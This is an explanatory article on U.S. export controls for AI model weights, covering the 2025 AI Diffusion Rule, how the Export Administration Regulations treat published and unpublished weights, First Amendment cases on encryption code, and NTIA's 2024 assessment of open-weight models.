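# U.S. export controls on AI model weights and the line between closed and open models

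## What are model weights, and how do U.S. export controls work?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. U.S. export controls are the federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad or share with foreigners. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models if their developers keep the weights private. The rule did not cover weights that anyone can download. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress.

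### What is in the file

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user gives it. Developers write the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, in ordinary code, but at that stage the program's output is close to meaningless. They then train the model by feeding in large quantities of data, while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Those numbers are the weights, and they are stored in a file. After enough rounds of adjustment, the outputs become useful.

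The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. In this rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained why it singled out model weights. Architectures are often public, or a rival can reverse-engineer them, but weights for an advanced model come only from training, which takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

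Model weights are very easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most people never touch the weights of the models they use. They have hosted access: they type into an app, or their software calls a programming interface, and the provider runs the model on its own servers. The provider can log the prompt, filter the answer, suspend the account or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware depends on none of this. They can run the model privately for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on data of their own choosing, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. (Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, but then the provider sees the data and decides what to allow.)

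Safeguards are fragile once a model's weights are out, in large part because of fine-tuning. Developers block dangerous requests partly with filters around the model and partly by training the model to refuse. Someone who obtains the weights gets the model without the filters and can try to remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that access to the weights makes it "easier to remove these safeguards". It was more worried that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop after one leak.

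The same access also has good uses. A researcher with the weights can record the intermediate values a model computes while it works on a prompt, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. Someone using a hosted model normally sees only its inputs and outputs.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but under the stricter definition an open-source model must also come with its training code, enough information about the training data for others to build something similar, and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Many models that developers advertise as open source are only open-weight, so outsiders can run and modify them but can't reconstruct how they were made.

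The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually sells hosted access instead. Giving a copy to a business partner under a confidentiality agreement does not make the model open. For export purposes, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a closed-weight model as one "with weights that are not published", so secrecy about the training data or code does not affect whether a model counts as closed.

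### How big is 10^26?

The 2025 BIS rule covered closed weights only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations, or calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

A high-end AI chip from 2024 can sustain roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 2 × 10^11 seconds, or more than 6,000 years, to reach the threshold. Twenty thousand chips working together would need 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. Reaching the threshold is therefore a project for a company with a very large data centre, and a university laboratory would not cross it by accident.

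The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability. This measure is practical because developers set a "compute budget" before training starts, so a company knows in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. BIS also cited a general consensus among researchers that more computation goes with better performance, *given a fixed architecture*. However, two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a good deal in what they can do. BIS acknowledged in the same document that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability out of the same computation, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

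### The export system

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares three bodies of U.S. law that restrict what crosses the border for security reasons. The Treasury Department runs economic sanctions against particular countries and people. The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department, through BIS, controls "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or similar uses. Commercial AI falls mostly in this last group.

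BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's summary, the Act gives the President power to control exports and some risky conduct by U.S. persons, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce may keep a list of controlled items, require licences, and investigate and punish violations. Congress also said that controls should focus on core technologies that could pose a serious national security threat, and required the government to keep assessing how controls affect U.S. technological leadership. Arguments against controlling some models can therefore draw on the statute.

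The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter works through them as a series of questions, and the order matters.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, nearly everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as are U.S.-origin items wherever they are. So are some foreign-made items that contain U.S. components or come from U.S. technology. The important exclusion here is for published material. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, but the exporter has to check whether it does.

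Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how to read one. The 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for closed weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for "technology", as opposed to D for software. The last three digits narrow down the entry, and the range from 000 to 099 generally indicates a national security control. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Most EAR99 items need no licence, though Cremean notes that controls on dangerous end uses and particular end users still apply.

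Each entry gives its reasons for control, and a table called the Commerce Country Chart shows which reasons trigger a licence requirement for which countries. In Part 738, BIS works through the example of an invented product bound for Chad. The product's entry lists three reasons for control, but nuclear nonproliferation covers only another item in the entry, which leaves national security and anti-terrorism. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. Some entries bypass the chart, including the one for closed weights, whose licence requirement covered every country.

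The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 740* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export without a licence under stated conditions. An exporter who uses one certifies that the shipment meets the conditions, and BIS can suspend or revoke an exception without notice. In the Chad example, the exception for low-value shipments does not apply because it is limited to $5,000. The 2025 rule created an exception for closed weights called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed countries and territories, if the recipient had certain security measures in place.

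If no other route is available, the exporter applies for a licence. BIS may review the application under a presumption of approval, which means it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade BIS to grant it. For advanced chips, the 2025 rule applied a presumption of approval to buyers in the listed countries and a presumption of denial to China and other countries of concern.

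Sources disagree about how the Bureau of Industry and Security would treat license applications for closed weights. The bureau wrote in its explanation of the rule that a presumption of denial would apply to "every license application", since even one diversion could be extremely dangerous. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* reports a presumption of approval for a list of allies. The difference would matter to a company that wanted to send weights to an ally such as Canada but could not meet the security conditions of the exception. The bureau's explanation is the better authority on what the bureau intended.

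### One set of weights, four cases

Suppose a company in California has trained a closed-weight model using 2 × 10^26 operations. ECCN 4E091 as written covers the weights, whether or not Commerce enforces it. In each case below, the first question is whether the company's act counts as an export of something subject to the EAR. If it does, the second is whether that export needs a licence.

**The company sends the weights to its office in Dublin.** This is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's scope rules define the term to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", with no exception for a company sending a file to itself. If the Dublin office forwards the weights to Singapore, that is a *reexport*, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it passes them to an unrelated Irish firm, that is an *in-country transfer*, a change of end user or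 end use within the same foreign country. The 2025 rule required a licence for all three, subject to the AIA exception. A U.S. company with a properly secured Irish office could probably have used that exception. A much smaller model would fall outside 4E091, and the company could normally send it to Dublin without a licence if no other entry covered it.

Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the material is end-to-end encrypted to a sufficient standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country of concern. But knowingly giving someone the password or other means to unlock controlled material requires authorisation comparable to that for giving them the material itself.

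**The company shows the weights to a foreign employee in California.** The regulations cover this even though nothing leaves the country. A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer born in India who later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. Green card holders count as U.S. persons, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* explains, so a release to them is not a deemed export. A release can happen without sharing a file, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* page lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

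The deemed export rule is settled, but how it applies to model weights is less clear. It covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and weights don't fit neatly into any of these categories. BIS classed advanced closed weights as technology by giving their entry the letter E, so the rule covers them, although the same document describes AI models as "software programs". For weights outside that entry, the ordinary definitions leave the classification open. There is also some doubt about whether showing someone weights counts as a release. Inspection counts only if it *reveals* technology or source code, and a few screens of numbers reveal very little of what a copy of the file would provide.

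**The company posts the weights on a public website for anyone to download.** Under the ordinary rules, unclassified technology or software is "published" and not subject to the EAR if its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting on the internet is one of the listed ways to publish, so in the simple case the company does not reach the questions about lists, countries and licences. A download page whose terms forbid passing the file on is a less simple case. ECCN 4E091 also covered only unpublished weights. As the rule was written, a company could publish this file worldwide without the licence or exception it needed to send the unpublished file to an office in Dublin.

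**The company answers a prompt from a user in another country.** Almost all foreign use of closed-weight models takes this form. The weights stay on a server in California, and only the model's response is sent abroad. If the response contains controlled technical information, sending it could be an export of that information, just as emailing it could be. The ordinary definitions leave unclear whether the user's access to the model is itself an export, because they deal with items that someone ships, transmits or reveals, and the user receives no copy of the weights.

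## Why does published material fall outside the export rules?

Published material falls outside the Export Administration Regulations because of a rule that BIS wrote and can change. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes most published technology and software from the regulations, and § 734.7 defines "published". BIS already keeps some encryption software and files for making guns under the regulations even when they are published. It could easily draft a similar exception for model weights, but defending it in court would be harder. Requiring a licence before publication may violate the First Amendment, though lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects weights at all.

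### What counts as published

Posting a file on a public website is only one way to publish it. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* also lists subscriptions open to anyone who wants one, public libraries and unlimited distribution at an open conference. The list follows the words "such as", so other routes can count too if the public gets the material "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Paid material can still count as published, since the subscription clause covers people who *purchase* it.

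The exclusion starts when the public can get the material, so announcing a release date is not enough. Suppose a company plans to publish a very large model next month and sends the weights to a foreign cloud provider now, so that the provider can offer the model on launch day. The company is exporting an unpublished file, and if a control covers that file, it needs a licence or an exception.

The rules are looser for academic work. People may share a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" before publication if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The recipients must be co-authors, editors, reviewers, organisers of open conferences or researchers doing fundamental research, which roughly means research whose results the researchers are free to share. A weights file that accompanies a conference paper might qualify, but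 the cloud provider's copy almost certainly would not. Under BIS's § 734.8, technology or software that results from fundamental research is also outside the rules if the researchers intend to publish it. That section does not exempt controlled material that researchers receive as an input to their work.

Weights that a thief posts online might count as published for everyone who downloads them later, even if the thief broke the export rules in getting them online. Nothing in § 734.7 requires the publisher to own the material or have permission. Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication could face penalties under other laws for publishing without it, but the transaction was still not subject to the EAR. The answer is old and concerned a research paper, so BIS might well resist extending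 it to stolen weights.

### Weights with conditions attached

Developers often release weights under a licence with conditions. Some conditions, such as a ban on military use or a fee for large companies, limit what people may do with the model but leave them free to pass on copies. On a plain reading, those weights are still published. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* supports this reading by analogy, since public encryption source code stays public even if its owner charges a royalty on commercial products developed from it.

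A licence that forbids redistribution is harder to reconcile with the definition. Even here, BIS may apply it less strictly than the wording suggests. Its guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps as a common example of publicly available software, and free apps usually come with terms that forbid users to redistribute them. But the page deals only with encryption, so a developer who relied on that example for weights would be taking a risk.

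Some licences allow redistribution only if the same terms accompany each copy. Many ordinary open-source licences have this condition, and BIS treats open-source code as public, so the condition alone probably doesn't stop material from counting as published.

The regulation does not mention sign-up forms. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls", which could rule out even a form asking for an email address, but this summary has no legal force. A form that automatically gives the file to everyone who completes it looks much like a subscription open to any individual. If the developer's staff read the applications and reject people because of their country or employer, the file is no longer available to anyone who wants it, and the case for calling it published is weak.

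Publication of one model does not carry over to everything built from it. In the encryption guidance, BIS warns that a product is not public merely because it contains public code. By analogy, a company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result private has a new, unpublished file. (The January 2025 control relied on the same exclusion to leave open weights alone, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains.)

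### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government did not apply the exclusion to encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Officials feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and leave U.S. intelligence agencies unable to read foreign communications.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-size string that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. His source code, the human-readable text of the program, took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own.

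He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed one for the code, for instructions in English and for the academic paper describing the method. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Under its new rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. The same code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book.

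In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority treated the licensing scheme as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Bernstein could challenge the whole scheme without first applying for a licence if the scheme gave officials wide discretion and was closely enough connected to expression.

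Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority considered little better than no limit on their discretion. In treating source code as expression, the judges relied on evidence that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code also makes computers do things, but the majority rejected the argument that "one drop" of functionality could remove constitutional protection.

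The judges then tested the scheme against three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

1. The restraint must last only for a brief, specified period.
2. The speaker must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards. Commerce had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and the regulations did not allow judicial review. The majority did not need to decide whether the third safeguard applied.

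The judges also expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to communicate. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive. They did not rule out prior restraints for national security, but the government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and it had not argued that encryption met that test.

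Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, regarded encryption source code as mainly a tool because most people who receive it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that the whole scheme was invalid.

In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the majority opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The opinion, which people cite for the idea that "code is speech," therefore has no binding force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government then loosened its rules, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and the trial judge ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Some accounts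 say the case ended in a settlement, but the Clearinghouse's history is more detailed and includes the 2003 judgment.

Peter Junger's case produced a ruling that still stands. Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted were controlled. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy that contained the controlled software.

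In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed a trial judge's ruling against Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must then show that the harms are real and that the regulation will reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges accepted that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. Because Commerce had just changed the rules, they did not decide whether it did so here or whether Junger could challenge the whole scheme.

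In January 2000, a notice relaxed the controls on publicly available encryption source code, partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development (Federal Register, 2000). Such code is now outside the EAR. Someone who publishes a non-standard method of encryption must email BIS and a second government office the code or its web address, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

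### Two subjects with special treatment

Under one of the two exceptions in the current § 734.7, published encryption software in the main controlled category stays subject to the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Public source code meets them easily, as does a compiled program whose source code is also public. A company that posts a compiled program but keeps the source code private may have to classify it as mass-market software before the free download falls outside the rules.

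The other exception, for firearms, is newer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contained only the encryption exception, and BIS added this one in January 2020. Posting software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, online does not take it out of the export rules if the file is ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A book explaining how to make the same part could still count as published.

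Both exceptions focus on what a file can do. For encryption, BIS states in § 742.15 that the controls exist because of the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not because of any ideas it may convey. The wording closely follows the argument the government made against Bernstein.

An exception for weights could follow the gun exception, which covers files ready for a machine, and cover ready-to-run weights above some level of capability. Alternatively, it could follow the lighter encryption approach and let developers publish after notifying BIS. A full licensing requirement would be the most restrictive option and the easiest to challenge as a prior restraint.

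### Regulation and statute

BIS could amend § 734.7 without new legislation, and Cremean expects courts to uphold most of what the agency does under the Export Control Reform Act. When BIS identifies an emerging technology for control, however, the Act requires it to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. If people can already download comparable foreign models, a control on open weights would be hard to justify on the last factor.

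The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks like a more serious obstacle. It lets the President restrict transactions with foreign countries during a declared emergency, and it is the basis for many economic sanctions. Congress barred the President from using these powers to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium.

But the exemption limits only the powers in that Act. For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the older export control statute had lapsed and presidents used those emergency powers to keep the EAR in force. The exemption was therefore relevant to export rules, though it did not cover exports controlled on certain national security, nonproliferation or antiterrorism grounds. BIS now relies on the 2018 Act, so the exemption would not stop it from amending § 734.7.

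The statute's exemption for informational materials could matter if a president used emergency powers directly, for example to ban Americans from downloading Chinese open-weight models. A court might then have to decide whether weights qualify. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks. A weights file is information in the everyday sense, but it does not look much like any of these.

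### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment overrides both the regulation and the statute, but the encryption cases give only partial guidance on how it applies to weights. Weights resemble object code more than source code, and the *Bernstein* majority declined to consider object code.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are instructions for machines. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code for a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights, and a real model has billions of them. He answers the objection that weights convey information about the model with an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If everything that conveys information about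 itself counted as expression, the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A person might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a restriction might interfere with people's right to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would interfere with players' rights. He doubts the second point helps much, because most people use hosted models and never need the weights. That reply is less convincing for people who want to use a model privately or change it in ways no provider allows.

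He returned to the subject with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of a California bill that would have restricted some releases of dangerous models. They argue that no human writes weights or can read them. Even if weights were partly expressive, a law aimed at what the weights do would face only *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than necessary. They accept that some laws would fail this test, such as one under which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

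Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, though only for models trained on language. He separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights, which he classifies as data. Those data encode a huge collection of human speech that people have selected and weighted. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive activity. Paradis thinks the same principle protects a developer's choice of training data. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

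He also argues that speech need not be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, and the First Amendment protects music even though it has no literal meaning. If he is right, a law that targets language models must survive *strict scrutiny*, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A threshold based only on training operations would be vulnerable because it does not measure what a model can do.

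The CD-ROM comparison resolves the complaint about readability, but a model still differs greatly from a CD-ROM. A CD-ROM decodes into a particular recording that somebody chose to share, whereas a model can produce endless answers, many contradictory, that its developer never saw. Paradis acknowledges this difference but argues that it is not decisive under existing doctrine. His case for protecting the selection of training data is stronger than his case for protecting every later transfer of the finished weights.

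TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's written output is protected speech. A court could agree and still uphold limits on distributing the model's weights if people could get similar output from a hosted model.

The outcome of a challenge could depend heavily on the evidence. Bernstein won before the panel partly because he submitted many statements from experts on how cryptographers communicate through source code, and the government submitted nothing to contradict them. A developer challenging a control on weights could call researchers who study models by examining and altering their weights. The government would probably respond with Kerr's padlock example, arguing that an object is not speech just because people can study it closely.

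If a court followed *Junger* and applied intermediate scrutiny, the control's practical effect would be central. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, observed that open weights would still pose risks if other countries with capable developers did not restrict them too. A challenger could cite this to argue that a U.S. control would not reduce the harm "in a direct and material way".

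### Licensing with speech safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is a sensible precaution for the government, because a court that decided weights were speech could strike down a scheme for lacking those protections alone, without weighing the evidence that a model was dangerous.

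The *Freedman* safeguards suggest that such a system would need a fixed deadline for BIS to decide, with no open-ended referral to the President. A developer whose application was denied could get a quick court ruling, and on the strictest reading BIS would have to go to court itself and prove the danger. The *Bernstein* majority also objected to officials' discretion, so the system would need definite criteria, such as a model's measured ability to help with particular kinds of attack.

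The existing export system is poorly suited to this. BIS still reviews encryption licences case by case for consistency with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", the same standard the majority found far too loose in 1999. Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims, as Bernstein did. BIS could add deadlines and clearer criteria to its own regulations, but guaranteeing prompt and full judicial review would probably require an act of Congress.

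Wide discretion can also discourage criticism even if officials never abuse it. The *Bernstein* majority cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which encryption vendors said they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the export rules because they were at the mercy of the people who applied them. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model would have the same reason to keep quiet, whether or not the weights are speech.

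## What did the government conclude about open weights in 2023 and 2024?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, then report to the President on their risks, their benefits and the regulatory options. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the work. In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, because it had too little evidence that restrictions were justified. It did not rule out restrictions on future models.

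Meanwhile, other Commerce Department officials were considering export controls on closed models. In May 2024, a House committee approved a bill that could have applied to both open and closed models.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A follow-up order that month, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reprints, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under the old order that conflicted with the new policy. NTIA's report contained advice, not rules, so there was little in it to rescind.

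### What NTIA asked, and who answered

Section 4.6 dealt with "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that are trained on broad data, work across many kinds of task and have at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially, weights). They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

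In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA requested public comment by 27 March on about forty questions. The agency asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after release. It also asked how many recipients make a model "widely available", suggesting 10,000 or a million as possible answers, and whether the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, above which developers had to report to Commerce, would stay useful in the long term.

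NTIA received 332 comments. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) describes several about export rules. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, warned that putting all large models under the strictest oversight, including export controls, could hold back innovation without measurably reducing risk. Microsoft wanted developers to be free to choose their own licence terms and distribution methods.

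Microsoft also asked NTIA to work with BIS so that the government's definition of an "open" model would match the definition of "published" in the export regulations. Otherwise, one part of Commerce could consider a model open while another considered it unpublished because of the terms of its licence. The developer might then need an export licence for a model it had already put on the internet.

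Civil society groups mostly defended openness. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and others, argued that open models let researchers and journalists examine how AI affects different demographic groups. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) objected to the premise of the exercise. In its view open models are not inherently riskier than closed ones, and the law should not impose different duties on the two. (Taken at its word, that argument also counts against an export control that covers only closed models.)

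The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted BIS to develop a strategy covering everything from chip manufacture to model weights. It saw open weights as a way around the chip controls, since a Chinese laboratory could download a model that it lacked the chips or money to train. But CNAS also saw an advantage in keeping Chinese developers dependent on American models. It raised the possibility of encouraging the spread of U.S. models that matched or slightly outperformed Chinese ones, while discouraging that of the most advanced U.S. models.

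The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended preparing export controls but not imposing them yet. It thought the controls should cover only models with dangerous biological capabilities, and that officials should first check whether similar models were available from countries the U.S. and its allies could not control. G.S. Hans of Cornell's First Amendment Clinic predicted that any control on weights would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge, since other courts had relied on the reasoning of the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

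### Marginal risk

In the report that followed, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency judged open weights by their *marginal risk*, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do. To count as marginal, a risk had to satisfy three conditions, and NTIA held the benefits to the same standard:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones.
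2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

Suppose a new open-weight model writes convincing phishing emails. The risk fails the first condition if hosted models write them just as readily, and the second if criminals can get equally good results from templates on the web. It fails the third if last year's open-weight model writes them just as well, because withholding the new model would then protect nobody.

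NTIA adopted this approach so that the government would not restrict open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Most commenters agreed with it. A weakness of the third condition is that each release in a long series might add too little danger to seem worth stopping, even as the total danger becomes large. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but the three conditions include no way to add up these small increases.

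Researchers also mostly study models that are already out, so they learn little about what the next one will do. A restriction would be of little use after a model's release, yet NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify one "might arise only after" developers had released the models in question.

### The benefits

NTIA expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on top of models. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one, and no provider can cut off the start-up's access after deciding it has become a rival. NTIA expected little effect on competition among the companies that train the largest models, because training costs too much. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, whereas the government's proposed AI research resource had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

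Universities and non-profits benefit similarly. They can reproduce each other's results, test changes to a model and study safety problems without having a large model of their own. NTIA's example was Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, which researchers used to study how human feedback shapes a model's behaviour. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though insufficient for exhaustive testing.

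One benefit of open weights is privacy. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to the developer. Companies that use AI to look for intrusions in their own networks can also keep their data private this way.

NTIA also saw a foreign policy benefit. If good American models are free, other countries have less reason to build their own or adopt models from countries such as China, and the United States has more influence over technical standards.

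The agency qualified several of these points. Developers of open-weight models generally don't see how people use them, so they miss feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. A large company might also give away a model to make its own technology the standard, and become more dominant as a result. NTIA mostly explained how the benefits would arise rather than measuring their size.

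### The risks

Developers cannot recall published weights. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA also found that the countermeasures a hosted provider can use did not work reliably on open-weight models, although people can get around the safeguards on closed models too.

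NTIA wrote that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than material already on the internet. Anyone trying to build such a weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and practical skill. The agency was more worried about future models, especially any that reasoned better over many steps or learned from confidential data. So its advice rested partly on a judgement about mid-2024 models, and it expected that judgement to need revisiting.

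NTIA thought the most significant near-term effect of open weights on cyberattacks might be on phishing and similar tricks. It called the overall marginal risk unclear, because attackers already had many free tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws.

The clearest example of harm already occurring from open weights was sexual abuse imagery, including images of children and fake nude pictures of real people. Anyone with a set of pictures can fine-tune an open-weight image model to produce such imagery, and no provider can block the request. The models in use had fewer than 10 billion parameters, well below the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so a restriction limited to dual-use foundation models would not have covered them.

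NTIA discussed foreign governments at length. Many American open-weight models were better than most closed models developed abroad, and a rival country could use them for target recognition or drone swarms, or save money on training and spend it elsewhere. OpenAI told the agency that controlling access to its model had helped it disrupt state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT. NTIA also inferred from this that such hackers might choose closed models even when open ones are available.

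### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, either promoting them or leaving them alone, and monitoring them while building the ability to respond.

Restrictions could range from a ban on publication to a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. They might keep a model trained on biological data away from people who would misuse it, or keep rival militaries from gaining a head start. But they would also make advanced models harder to scrutinise, slow safety research and perhaps drive investment and talent abroad.

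Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would keep the regulatory burden low and help academic researchers. It would also leave the government less able to understand the risks or deal with them if they materialised.

NTIA chose monitoring even though it would be expensive, would burden smaller companies and could expose trade secrets. It did so partly because a ban would cut off some of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was a good idea. The Open Technology Institute, which favours openness, welcomed the result and the focus on marginal risk in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

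### What would have triggered restrictions

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out the monitoring plan in three steps, the first of which is to collect evidence. The government would do its own research, fund outside research and encourage audits of advanced models, making some audits compulsory where it had the authority. Many of the audits would be of closed models. NTIA expected open models to acquire similar capabilities within months or years, so testing the best closed model would help the government anticipate what open models could later do.

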